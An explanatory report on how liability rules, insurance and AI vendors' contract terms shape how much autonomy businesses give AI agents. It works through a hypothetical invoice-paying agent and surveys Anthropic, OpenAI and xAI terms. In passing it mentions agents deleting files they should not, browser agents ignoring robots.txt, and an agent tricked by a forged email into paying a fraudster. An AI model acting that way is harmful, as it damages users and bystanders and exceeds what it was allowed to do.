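# How liability, insurance and contract terms shape the autonomy of AI agents on sale

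## What is an autonomy level, and who sets it?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software or other tools toward a goal, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. Businesses buy agents to write and run code, deal with customers, update records and pay bills. Some agents stop for a person's approval before every step, while others work unattended for long stretches. When an agent pays the wrong account or deletes the wrong file, who bears the loss depends mostly on the contract between seller and buyer, liability law, and any insurance either side holds. These also give sellers and buyers reasons to let an agent do more or less without approval.

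The word "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two vendors' definitions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. A program that follows a fixed script to pay approved bills every Friday would fit OpenAI's definition more easily than Anthropic's. Anthropic's study of its own customers, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), uses a plainer test. It counts any AI system as an agent if it has tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. That test suits questions of liability because it is based on actions, which are what lead to losses.

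### The parts of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish autonomy from agency. They define autonomy as how far an agent's designers intend it to work without its user, and agency as the agent's capacity to act, which depends on its tools. An agent that runs all day unwatched with only a calculator has more autonomy but less agency than one that has many tools and keeps asking its user for feedback.

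For liability purposes, an agent's autonomy level is how much it may do, for how long and with what access, before a person must approve or step in. Buyers and insurers have to consider both how closely an agent is supervised and what it can do, because an unsupervised payment tool can lose much more money than an unsupervised calculator.

An agent's access depends mostly on its tools. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes agents that work only in a sandbox (a closed space with no effect on other systems) from agents that reach a firm's internal databases or outside services. It also distinguishes reading data from changing it. These distinctions are less clear for computer-use agents, which use a screen and keyboard as a person would, because they can do nearly anything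 a person could do at the same machine.

Running time is easier to measure, but it is only a rough guide to autonomy. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median stretch of work before the agent stopped lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic calls duration an imperfect proxy, since a faster model finishes the same job sooner without being less autonomous. An agent can also take a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, in an instant.

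Money limits are more direct. IMDA gives the example of an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount. This threshold applies to each payment, not to the total, so a firm worried about many small mistakes also needs a daily or monthly ceiling.

Then there is the question of whether anyone can undo what the agent did. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, rank agents by reach on a five-step scale:

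- reasoning over text that someone supplies
- using safe local tools
- reading outside sources
- making changes that are cheap to reverse, such as drafts and pending records
- making changes that are costly to reverse, such as final filings and payments

They insist that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorised it. A manager's approval does not make a transfer easier to recall. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents looked irreversible. However, Claude classified the calls, and the figure is a poor guide to agents that handle money because almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo.

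Approval can work in two ways. Safin and Balta call a pause a checkpoint if it comes at a fixed step, whatever the agent has produced, and escalation if the agent stops because it judges that it should not go on. A checkpoint leaves a clear record of where a person had to look. Escalation takes less of people's time, but it does nothing when the agent is confidently wrong.

### Five roles for the user

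Feng and colleagues rank autonomy by the role left to the user, much as engineers rank driving automation by what remains for the driver. Only that role changes between levels, while the model, tools and surroundings stay the same. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, so a very capable agent can have the lowest autonomy level and a weak one can run alone on a narrow task. The table applies their levels to an invented agent with access to a company's email, accounts and bank.

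| Level | User's role | Division of work | The agent that pays invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | A clerk opens each invoice, has the agent extract the amount and due date, and decides what to pay |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks; the user can take over at any point | The agent matches invoices to orders while the clerk handles disputes and edits the payment list directly |
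| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for direction and preferences | The agent plans the month's payments and asks how to treat a part-delivered order; the clerk comments and the agent revises the plan |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone except for obstacles and consequential actions | The agent pays small bills itself and asks for a yes or no on anything above $5,000 |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision; the user can watch and can shut it off | The agent pays every invoice it classes as valid, and the clerk reads the log |

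The difference between a consultant and an approver is easy to miss. A consultant helps shape a decision, while an approver accepts or rejects one the agent has already made.

The scales also define the top level differently. In Feng and colleagues' scale, an observer cannot change the agent's course and has only an emergency off-switch. Safin and Balta's adaptation of that scale lets the observer intervene. IMDA's version has four levels instead of five, and at the highest the firm may audit the agent's actions afterwards. A contract or insurance form that referred to "level 5" without defining it would risk a dispute.

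A product also usually operates at more than one level. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) covers 30 agents, based on public documents and correspondence with developers, and includes single products that range from level 1 in ordinary chat to levels 3 to 5 in a research mode. Companies can also set levels by type of action. Dayos, a Singapore automation company, described to IMDA the agent that handles its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Based on those scores, the agent resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and an engineer signs off. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. These percentages come from Dayos, which sells the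 platform the agent runs on.

### What "shipping" autonomy can mean

A report that a company has shipped an autonomous agent may mean that the product can run unattended, that it does so by default, or that the contract permits customers to use it that way. One of these can be true without the others. HubSpot, a business software company, sells agents called Breeze that require approval by default, but Staufer and colleagues found that customers can set them to start automatically and run in the background without approval. The agents can therefore operate at level 5, although their default level is lower.

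Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), an article from a law firm that advises on technology contracts, describes contract terms under which customers should not rely on an AI system's outputs, and reads those terms as extending to an agent's actions. A customer on such terms can still let the agent pay bills all night, but at the customer's own risk.

The autonomy users give an agent can differ from the autonomy it can handle. Anthropic concluded from its data that models could handle more autonomy than users were giving them. That conclusion deserves some caution because the company earns more when people use its agents more, but the distinction doesn't depend on it.

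We need to keep these meanings apart to judge whether legal pressure changes what an agent does. A vendor that fears lawsuits can remove the bank connection, turn approval on by default, or rewrite its terms. The first two change what the agent does. Rewriting the terms shifts the loss to the customer, and affects the agent only if the customer responds by tightening the settings.

### From the model vendor to the bystander

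One agent usually involves several companies. A model vendor trains the general-purpose model. An agent vendor builds a product around it, with tools and an interface. The deployer is the business or public body that puts the agent to work, and the user is the person who gives it tasks. A third party is someone the agent harms who has no contract with the vendor or the deployer.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic and OpenAI as examples of model vendors, the coding company Cursor and the legal AI company Harvey as examples of firms that build on their models, and the bank JP Morgan Chase as an example of a deployer. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and several co-authors work for insurers, so the group has an interest in how the market develops. Anthropic's constitution for Claude likewise distinguishes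 the company from the "operators" who build on its models and from end users. One company can have several of these roles. OpenAI makes both the model and the product in ChatGPT Agent, and a bank that builds its own agent is both agent vendor and deployer.

In the invoice example each of them holds different settings:

- **Model vendor:** how readily the model stops to ask. Anthropic trains Claude to put clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous.
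- **Agent vendor:** which tools and modes exist, what the defaults are, and whether there is a stop button. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents.
- **Deployer:** which bank account and mailbox the agent can reach, the payment threshold, and who may approve.
- **User:** the task itself, the answer to each approval prompt (a request to confirm an action before the agent takes it), and the decision to interrupt.

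Third parties have almost no control over an agent's autonomy level. Website owners can use a robots.txt file to ask automated visitors to keep out, but Staufer and colleagues report that browser agents often ignore it.

Nobody sets the autonomy level alone. Anthropic says the model, the user and the product together determine an agent's autonomy in practice. When an agent is sold to a business, the deployer also has a part, because it controls what the agent can access. An agent without a bank login, for example, cannot pay anyone. Staufer and colleagues conclude that this division of labour leaves no single party clearly responsible. HubSpot cannot foresee every use its customers will make of Breeze, and those customers cannot inspect the underlying model.

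### Claims, contracts and policies

Suppose the invoice agent reads a forged email and sends $80,000 to a fraudster. The deployer may have a contract claim against the agent vendor if the vendor broke a promise in their agreement. Clifford Chance reports that suppliers typically provide software "as is", a disclaimer under which they take no responsibility for its accuracy or its fitness for the customer's purpose.

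Even if the disclaimer doesn't block the deployer's claim, the contract's liability cap limits how much the other side can owe it. Clifford Chance finds that caps often equal the fees the customer paid. Under such a cap, a deployer that paid $12,000 in fees and lost $80,000 would still be $68,000 short if it won its case outright. Many contracts also exclude liability for some kinds of loss entirely, including lost profits and lost data.

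An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims. Software suppliers tend to offer narrow indemnities, if any, mostly for claims that the product infringed someone's intellectual property. These would not cover losses from a misdirected payment.

A tort claim needs no contract. It rests on duties that the law imposes on everyone, and it is the usual route for a third party, such as a stranger whose bank details the agent emailed to a thief. In negligence, the injured person must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the injured person must still prove the harm and its cause, but not carelessness. Product claims under strict liability generally also require proof of a defect, such as a design defect, which is a fault in how the maker designed the product rather than in how it made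 one unit.

The vendor's liability cap does not generally bind someone who never agreed to it. But if that person wins a claim against the deployer, the cap may limit how much the deployer can recover from the vendor. Some laws also override contract terms. Clifford Chance notes that in certain jurisdictions, no clause can remove liability for death or injury caused by negligence.

Insurance moves some of the remaining loss to an insurer in exchange for a premium, which the policyholder pays up front. The limit is the most the insurer will pay, usually over a year, and the deductible is the part of each loss the policyholder bears first. With a limit of $1 million and a deductible of $10,000, an insurer that covered the misdirected payment would owe $70,000.

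Whether it covers the payment depends partly on the type of insurance. Trout and colleagues distinguish first-party insurance, which covers losses to the policyholder's own money, systems or business, from liability insurance, which covers claims that other people bring. The missing $80,000 is a first-party loss and the stranger's lawsuit is a liability claim, so a firm may have cover for one and not the other. An exclusion, a clause that removes a type of loss from the policy, can rule out cover for either.

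Insurance cover for AI losses is affirmative when the policy names them as insured, and silent when it neither names nor excludes them. With silent cover, the insurer may owe money for a risk it never priced, and the deployer may not learn whether it is covered until it makes a claim.

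## How does bearing the loss change how much autonomy a firm allows?

A firm that uses an AI agent has to decide which of the agent's actions a person should check. Checks take staff time and prevent some losses. If the firm would bear those losses itself, it has reason to check whenever the checks cost less than the losses they prevent, but if someone else would bear them, it can save money by letting the agent work alone.

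### When review pays

Suppose the invoice-paying agent from the earlier example gets 0.1% of payments wrong, and each wrong payment permanently loses $5,000. The expected loss is then $5 per invoice. If having a clerk review each payment before it is sent costs $3 and catches 80% of the errors, the review prevents $4 of expected loss. A deployer that bears every loss therefore saves a net $1 per invoice by paying for the review.

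Now suppose the deployer bears only 40% of the losses. Review still prevents $4 of loss, but it saves the deployer only $1.60, so the deployer won't spend $3 on it. At these prices, the deployer has to bear at least 75% of the losses for review to cover its cost.

Even a deployer that bears every loss will not always review the agent's payments. If the vendor halves the error rate, review prevents only $2 of loss but still costs $3, so the deployer will let the agent pay unsupervised. This also lowers the total cost to everyone.

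| Deployer's position | Cost per invoice without review | Cost per invoice with review | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears every loss | $5.00 | $4.00 | Review |
| Bears 40% of losses | $2.00 | $3.40 | No review |
| Bears every loss, at half the error rate | $2.50 | $3.50 | No review |

Most firms would review only some of an agent's actions. Suppose that a fifth of the invoices come from new suppliers and go wrong 0.4% of the time, while the rest go wrong 0.025% of the time. The average is still 0.1%. Review prevents $16 of expected loss on a new supplier's invoice and $1 on any other, so a deployer that bears every loss will review only the new suppliers' invoices. Its average cost falls to $2.40 an invoice. A deployer that bears 40% of the losses makes the same choice, because reviewing a new supplier's invoice still saves it $6.40. If a firm can tell risky actions from safe ones,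 even partial liability can be enough to keep a person reviewing the risky ones. Under full liability, the agent in this example still processes four in five invoices without review.

### Care and activity

A firm can reduce accidents by taking more care each time it does something risky, or by doing it less often. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) showed that the two main liability rules affect these choices differently. In the paper's driving example, even careful drivers hit some pedestrians. Under negligence, a driver who takes due care owes nothing for those accidents, and so has no reason to count them when deciding how much to drive. Under strict liability, the driver pays for every accident, and so drives only when the trip is worth more than its expected harm.

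*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the field, summarizes this in a formula. Let *x* be the amount spent on care per use, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm. Each use then costs society *x + p(x)h* on average. For a reviewed invoice, that is $3 plus 0.02% of $5,000, or $4. Under strict liability, the firm pays for both care and harm. Under negligence, a firm that takes due care pays only *x*, so it ignores the $1 of expected harm when it decides how much work to give the agent.

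The expected $1 of harm per invoice from errors that review misses can decide whether a firm uses the agent at all. Suppose that strangers suffer all the harm, that courts regard review as due care, and that the agent saves $3.50 of staff time per invoice before the $3 cost of review. Under negligence, the firm reviews each payment, gains 50 cents per invoice and uses the agent for all of them. Under strict liability, it would also owe the expected $1, so it would lose 50 cents per invoice and would do better to return to paying by hand (ignoring the mistakes people make).

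Setting an agent's autonomy involves choices about both care and activity. Whether a clerk must approve each payment is a question of care, and how many tasks the agent gets is a question of activity. Negligence liability mainly affects care, and only the parts of it that a court can observe. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the mirror, which is hard to observe. A court can likewise find out whether a firm required approval, but will struggle to establish how closely the clerk read the invoices. Strict liability gives the firm a reason to care about the clerk's attention too, because the firm pays for whatever the clerk misses.

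In practice, negligence is the usual rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. They also generally require that the activity be uncommon, though *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) argues against this requirement. Office agents are becoming common and few are dangerous in the way explosives are, so a business that uses one will mostly face liability for negligence. This gives the business a legal reason to supervise the agent properly, but much less reason to limit how much the agent does.

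### Losses inside and outside the contract

Vendors and customers can bargain over who bears the loss when an agent makes a wrong payment. Suppose these errors cost an average of $5 an invoice without review, and that having a clerk review payments costs $3 and cuts the losses to $1. A vendor that promised to repay every wrong payment would have to add $5 an invoice to its price, or only $1 if the customer agreed to review payments and the vendor could check that it did. The customer would choose review, because the total would be $4 instead of $5. If the customer bore the losses itself, it would face the same totals and make the same choice. The contract determines whether the cost of errors appears in the price or in the customer's losses, but the agent is under the same supervision either way.

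No such bargain is possible with third parties. Shavell assumes that a potential injurer would find it too difficult to reach an agreement with every potential victim. Suppose that 60% of the losses fall on strangers who never recover them. If the vendor and deployer skip review, together they save $1.40 an invoice, while the strangers lose $2.40. Both groups would gain if the strangers paid the firms between $1.40 and $2.40 an invoice to keep the review, but nobody knows in advance who the strangers will be. Redrafting the contract won't help, because both firms are better off without review. Something outside the contract, such as tort liability, has to make the firms pay for the strangers' losses.

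Bargains between vendor and customer can also fail if the customer doesn't know the risks. Shavell gives the example of diners who know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning, but can't tell which kitchens are clean. If restaurants are not liable, a clean one can't charge more for its meals, so none has a reason to spend money on hygiene. Similarly, a vendor that halved its agent's error rate couldn't charge more for the agent if buyers couldn't tell that it made fewer errors than others.

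A guarantee might solve this, because a vendor with a reliable agent can afford to offer one. But Shavell's survey points out that customers who underestimate a risk also undervalue a warranty against it. A buyer who believes that one payment in 10,000 goes wrong expects to lose 50 cents an invoice, so will turn down a guarantee priced at $5.

A liability cap can weaken a vendor's incentive to reduce errors. At 120,000 invoices a year, the unreviewed agent makes about 120 wrong payments, for an expected loss of $600,000. Suppose the vendor accepts responsibility for these errors but caps its liability at $60,000, which 12 wrong payments would use up. The vendor will owe $60,000 whether its agent makes 60 errors or 120. Liability therefore gives it no reason to pay for halving the errors, though it may still want to do so to win customers.

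The deployer, by contrast, bears all losses above the cap. Review would cost it $360,000 a year and prevent $480,000 of losses, none of which the vendor would have repaid. A low cap therefore weakens the vendor's reason to build a more accurate agent but doesn't weaken the deployer's reason to supervise the one it has.

### The cheapest avoider

If bargaining often fails, it matters more where the law initially places a loss. Calabresi and Melamed (1972) argue in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* that, for efficiency, accident costs should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Suppose the vendor can build in a check that compares each supplier's bank details with earlier payments and catches the same 80% of errors for 50 cents an invoice. The vendor can then avoid the loss most cheaply, and making the deployer bear it could mean spending $3 of a clerk's time on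 a check the vendor could do for 50 cents.

When nobody can be sure who the cheapest avoider is, as is often the case, Calabresi and Melamed suggest putting the cost on the party that can most easily get the cheapest avoider to act. This is a reason to put the cost on vendors or deployers rather than strangers, since vendors and deployers already have contracts with each other and can change the terms. A vendor facing claims could insist on approval for large payments, or charge more to customers who switch off the approval step. A stranger whose bank details the agent leaked has no such contract. Calabresi and Melamed treat efficiency as only one ground for assigning losses, alongside the distribution of wealth and other considerations of justice.

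Making the "cheapest avoider", the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost, bear the loss works best when one party could prevent the accident alone. Shavell notes that the idea assumes this. With AI agents, both firms usually need to take precautions, because the vendor can't stop a customer from giving the agent unlimited access to a bank account and the customer can't retrain the model.

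Shavell found that several liability rules can get both injurer and victim to take proper care, but that no rule based on their care and the harm done can also get both to choose the right amount of activity, because each would have to bear the whole loss and they can't both do so. In his example, the maker of a power mower compensates its owner for every accident. The owner may mow carefully, but has no reason to mow less often. A vendor that charged a flat fee for an agent and covered the loss from every error would have the same problem with a customer that kept finding new jobs for the agent.

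### Insurance and moral hazard

Insurance also moves losses away from the firm that supervises the agent. Its effect on supervision depends on whether the insurer can observe how the firm supervises. Insurers charge more than they expect to pay out, to cover their costs and profit. Suppose this extra charge, the loading, is 30% and the policy covers every wrong payment in full. If the deployer reviews payments, the expected loss is $1 an invoice and the premium is $1.30, which brings the total to $4.30 with the $3 cost of review. Without review, the premium is $6.50. Each option costs more on average than it would without insurance, but the policy protects the deployer from an unusually bad year.

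An insured deployer in this position has a slightly stronger reason to review than an uninsured one, because review cuts its premium by $5.20, whereas it would cut an uninsured deployer's losses by $4. At an error rate of 0.07%, for instance, an uninsured deployer would let the agent run alone and an insured one would keep the clerk.

If the insurer charges the same premium whether or not anyone reviews the payments, the deployer can save $3 an invoice by dropping the clerk. The insurer then pays for the extra errors and has to raise the premium to $6.50. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. The deployer ends up worse off too, paying $6.50 for protection that could have cost it $4.30. It would willingly promise to review every payment, but the insurer has little reason to rely on that promise if it can't check it.

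The usual remedy is partial cover. With a deductible of $4,000 per wrong payment, review saves the deployer $3.20 in expected deductibles, slightly more than the $3 it costs. However, the policy then covers only $1,000 of each $5,000 loss. Shavell shows that firms will choose partial cover when insurers can't observe care, and concludes that governments have no reason to interfere. But in his model strict liability fully compensates the injured, so it leaves out strangers who never recover their losses.

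Insurance can't make up for liability that the deployer doesn't bear. If the deployer is liable for 40% of the losses, a fully informed insurer will charge it $2.60 without review and 52 cents with review. Review would save the deployer $2.08 in premium but cost it $3, so it still lets the agent act without review.

### Insurance as part of the product

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai et al., 2026) combines these costs into a single condition. Automation is worthwhile when its expected benefit exceeds the combined cost of the insurance premium, controls such as review, and any remaining risk. Suppose the agent now saves $5 of staff time per invoice. With insurance alone, it costs $6.50 per invoice and isn't worth using. With review and full insurance, it costs $4.30, so adding review makes it profitable. Review lowers the agent's autonomy level on each payment, but it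 lets the firm use the agent for work its staff would otherwise do.

Xu and colleagues also distinguish premiums, which only transfer losses, from controls, which prevent them. As in the invoice example, they would have a person step in when the claims avoided are worth more than the review costs. They object to firms keeping review by default so that someone is accountable, whether or not it reduces losses. But their condition counts only losses that someone can claim under the insurance contract, so an agent could qualify as profitable despite harming a stranger if the harm never led to a claim.

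Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, centre their theory on that gap. They argue that the cost of having agents do work is falling much faster than the cost of checking it, and that the cost of checking depends on scarce human experience and on how long errors take to show up. A supplier's complaint may reveal a misdirected payment, but a software weakness can stay hidden for years.

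In their model a firm chooses a budget for checking, *B*, to minimise

*C(B) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − s(B))L*

Here *C(B)* is what the firm spends on checking, *L* is how much work its agents do, *s(B)* is the share of that work it can verify, *τ* measures how closely the agents follow human intentions, and *ℓ* is how much the firm itself pays when unverified work goes wrong. The firm spends more on checking when *ℓ* or *L* is higher, and less when its agents are better aligned. As *ℓ* approaches zero, the budget shrinks to the minimum and firms use agents on tasks that nobody checks. The deployer that bears 40% of its losses shows a mild form of this effect.

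Higher liability can therefore lead to more automation of some tasks and less of others. Firms budget more for checks, so they can both automate and verify a wider range of work. Where checking is still too expensive, Catalini and colleagues think a firm that can't cover the expected liability should hold off expanding.

They also predict that vendors will compete on the losses they are willing to cover, so that insurance "becomes the product boundary". Customers would buy a guaranteed result, and the work a vendor would guarantee would define what its agent was for. They reason that whoever runs the agent can see its errors and near misses as they happen, while an ordinary insurer relies on past claims. They expect vendors either to set up their own insurance units or to work closely with insurers. Their example is ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that launched an insured agent in February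 2026.

Prices would have to change as well. A flat fee lets customers take unlimited risks at the vendor's expense, so Catalini and colleagues propose a charge for each use plus a liability premium that depends on how hard the task is to verify. On the earlier figures, the vendor might add $1.30 for a reviewed invoice and $6.50 for an unreviewed one. Customers could still choose the more autonomous agent, but they would pay $5.20 more per invoice to save only $3 on the clerk's review. This forecast comes from a theoretical model and is supported by one product launch. It also conflicts with the "as is" terms that Clifford Chance describes as typical.

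### What the models assume

The invoice calculation needs a known error rate. A deployer with years of payment records might have one, but an update to the model could suddenly change it. Insurers know even less. Xu and colleagues had no closed insurance claims for AI agents, so they estimated the size of losses from public incidents. They also limit their method to agents with a defined role and restricted permissions. Uncertainty can also lead firms to allow less autonomy. Shavell finds that firms tend to take too much care when they can't predict what a court will consider adequate, which here could mean approval prompts that cost more than they save.

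Averages also don't show whether errors happen together. The example spreads 120 wrong payments over a year, but one fault in a shared model could misdirect thousands of payments for many customers on the same day. An insurer can't protect itself against such a fault by selling more policies.

The models mostly assume that whoever is liable can pay. A judgment-proof firm, one that cannot pay the damages it could owe, has little reason to prevent losses beyond the value of its assets.

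Finally, someone has to trace the harm to the agent and find it worth suing over. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the loss. If a person's bank details were equally likely to have leaked from any of three firms' agents, none of the firms would have to pay. Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim, and someone who has lost $500 won't spend $2,000 to recover it. A deployer that is legally liable for all losses may therefore expect to pay for much less than 75% of them, the share at which review becomes worthwhile.

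## What do vendors' terms say when an agent acts?

Vendors' standard terms put almost all the cost of an agent's mistakes on the customer. In the invoice example, the deployer would bear nearly every loss that doesn't fall on a third party, so it would have good reason to supervise the agent. A few clauses restrict what customers may use an agent for, but most let the customer decide how much autonomy it has.

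### Anthropic's consumer terms, clause by clause

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in effect since October 8, 2025, cover individuals who use Claude. They distinguish "Outputs", the responses Claude generates, from "Actions", the steps it takes on the user's behalf, "such as software manipulation, data processing, and system interactions". Because these terms name actions explicitly, readers don't have to infer that actions are covered, as Clifford Chance did with terms about outputs.

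Anthropic's terms make the user responsible for "all Actions", with no exception for those the user didn't want. The user also promises that they have whatever permissions an action needs and that directing Claude to take it won't break the law. If someone asks Claude to tidy a shared folder and it deletes a colleague's files, the terms make the user responsible for the deletion.

Users also accept that actions may contain errors or may not "operate as you intended", and that they should not rely on actions "without independently confirming their accuracy". A user can read a letter before sending it, but can check a bank transfer in time only if the agent stops for approval first. To follow the clause strictly, users would have to approve every action that mattered, but the clause doesn't require the software to wait for their approval.

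Two of Anthropic's restrictions on use explicitly mention actions. Users may not use actions to gain unauthorized access to a system or to deceive anyone, and they may not rely on actions to buy or sell securities. Anthropic bases the second restriction on the fact that it is not a registered investment adviser or a broker-dealer.

Anthropic's terms limit what a user can recover if an action goes wrong. Anthropic provides actions "as is", without any warranty, and excludes liability for all damages, including direct ones. If a court rejects that exclusion, the terms cap what Anthropic owes at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. A subscriber who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $120.

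ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, has conflicting records of this cap. Its *Limitation of Liability Cap* quotes a twelve-month period from a version it dates to May 2026, while its *Aggregate Liability Cap at Fees Paid or $100* quotes six months from a copy captured that month. Anthropic's own page gives six months, and it still carried the October 2025 date when ConductAtlas captured it on October 21, 2026.

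The user's liability, by contrast, has no cap. Anyone who accepts the terms agrees to indemnify Anthropic against claims and legal costs related to their use of Claude's actions. If Claude emailed a stranger's bank details to a thief and the stranger sued Anthropic, Anthropic could ask the user to pay its legal fees and any damages.

### The other consumer products

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect since January 1, 2026, are similar in structure but milder in two respects. They cap OpenAI's liability at twelve months' fees for the service concerned or $100, whichever is greater, and require only businesses and organizations to indemnify OpenAI. They exclude liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits and lost data, but not for direct losses up to the cap.

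OpenAI's rules on agents are in a separate document, *Service terms* (2026), which applies to both individuals and businesses and was last updated on November 13. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI added the section on agents on September 30, 2026. It covers "dots", which ConductAtlas describes as autonomous agents, and related features. Users decide what access and authority to give an agent, and are responsible for what it does, including any transaction it makes on their behalf. If it buys the wrong thing, they are to raise it with their bank or payment provider.

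OpenAI also requires users to provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing what the agent does. The clause doesn't define what oversight is appropriate, so it sets no autonomy level. But if, for example, a customer let an agent pay bills all night and it paid a fraudster, OpenAI could argue that the customer broke the contract by not watching it.

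The *Terms of Service* (2026) of SpaceXSI, xAI's successor, are dated October 27 and cover its Grok models. They list the riskiest things an agent might do, including sending messages, modifying files and dealing with financial institutions, and make the user responsible for "any consequences, costs, or liabilities arising therefrom". SpaceXSI also disclaims losses from hacking or tampering, except those caused by its own gross negligence or willful misconduct. If a forged email tricked an agent into making a payment, the company could also try to disclaim the loss under that clause.

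Loyal Agents, a project that wants AI agents to owe their users duties such as loyalty and care, compared the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Google's Gemini as they stood on April 19, 2026. It used four categories:

- **Express disclaimer:** the vendor denies that it is the user's legal agent or owes the user the duties that go with that role.
- **Implicit risk allocation:** the vendor shifts risk to the user without accepting any duty of loyalty.
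- **Silence:** the terms do neither.
- **Voluntary duties:** the vendor accepts defined obligations, such as to follow instructions or to ask for confirmation.

All four products fell into the second category, and paying for a subscription made no material difference. Loyal Agents advocates the fourth category, so it has an interest in showing that the big vendors haven't adopted it. But its classification fits the clauses above.

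The first category matters because in law an "agent" has long meant someone who acts for another person and owes that person loyalty. Loyal Agents found express disclaimers of this relationship only in business contracts. OpenAI's, for instance, states that OpenAI and the customer "are not legal partners or agents but are independent contractors". A consumer might argue that a vendor whose software shops or negotiates for them owes them more than the contract lists, though the other clauses would make that argument difficult.

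### What businesses get

Business terms are somewhat more generous. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas dates to June 17, 2025, cap each side's liability to the other at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 and xAI's enterprise *Terms of Service* (2024) have the same cap. OpenAI has since issued a version dated January 1, 2026, which keeps the twelve-month cap, according to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas.

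| Terms | Date | Who answers for the agent's actions | Most the vendor would owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer | October 8, 2025 | The user, for "all Actions" | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| OpenAI, consumer | January 1, 2026 | The user, under the service terms | Twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Google, consumer, according to Loyal Agents | May 22, 2024 | The user, as account holder | Twelve months' fees or $200, whichever is greater |
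| SpaceXSI, consumer | October 27, 2026 | The user, including all costs | Fees paid or $100, whichever is greater (April 2026 version) |
| Anthropic, business | June 17, 2025 | The customer, for all activity under its account | Twelve months' fees |
| OpenAI, business | January 1, 2026 | The customer, under the service terms | Twelve months' fees |
| xAI, business | December 23, 2024 | The customer; xAI disclaims all damage from outputs | Twelve months' fees |

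Anthropic's business terms define inputs and outputs but not actions. They make the customer responsible for all activity under its account, and for judging "where human review is appropriate" before using an output. An unattended agent uses its own outputs immediately, so the customer has to make that judgment when it chooses the agent's settings.

A customer needs grounds for a claim to recover even the capped amount. Anthropic's business terms contain no promise about how well the service performs. In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI promises that the service will match its documentation in all material respects. xAI makes a similar promise, but the remedy for a breach is a correction, a workaround or a refund of unused fees. Neither promise helps the customer much if the documentation warns that the agent makes mistakes.

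The excluded losses matter as much as the cap. Suppose the deployer that paid $12,000 in fees and lost $80,000 to a fraudster also finds that its agent has deleted order records, which cost $30,000 to rebuild. Under Anthropic's business terms, the deployer could claim at most $12,000 for the payment to the fraudster, and only if an arbitrator treated it as a direct loss. It would probably get nothing for the records, because the terms exclude lost data entirely. The exclusion would apply even if the records were the only loss and cost less than $12,000 to rebuild.

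OpenAI's 2025 agreement, unlike Anthropic's, lifts both the cap and the exclusion of indirect losses in cases of gross negligence (an extreme failure to take care) or willful misconduct. A customer could therefore recover its full loss by proving, for example, that OpenAI knowingly released an agent with a dangerous fault. An ordinary mistake by a model would fall far short of that standard.

Vendors accept the least liability for beta services. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap its liability for them at twelve months' fees or $1,000, whichever is less. If the deployer in the example had used a beta feature, its maximum claim would drop from $12,000 to $1,000. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI accepts no liability at all for beta services and warns that they haven't gone through the same security measures and audits as its other services. A vendor can thus release a more autonomous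 agent as a beta and learn from its failures while customers bear the losses. These terms give customers a reason to keep beta agents away from payments and important records.

### Indemnities cover copyright, not mistakes

Business customers do get one valuable protection, against third-party claims that they have violated intellectual property rights. If a customer faces such a claim over its paid use of Claude or over Claude's outputs, Anthropic will defend it and pay any damages a court awards. This also covers claims about the data Anthropic used for training. OpenAI offers a similar indemnity, with no cap under its 2025 business agreement, to enterprise customers and to companies that build products on its models through its API (application programming interface).

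None of this covers a misdirected payment, a deleted database or a leaked bank statement. Even for copyright claims, the promise may be narrower for agents than for chatbots. Anthropic excludes claims to the extent they arise from combining its services with technology it did not provide, and most business agents combine a model with other companies' tools. OpenAI has a similar exclusion, and another for customers who disabled or ignored its safety features.

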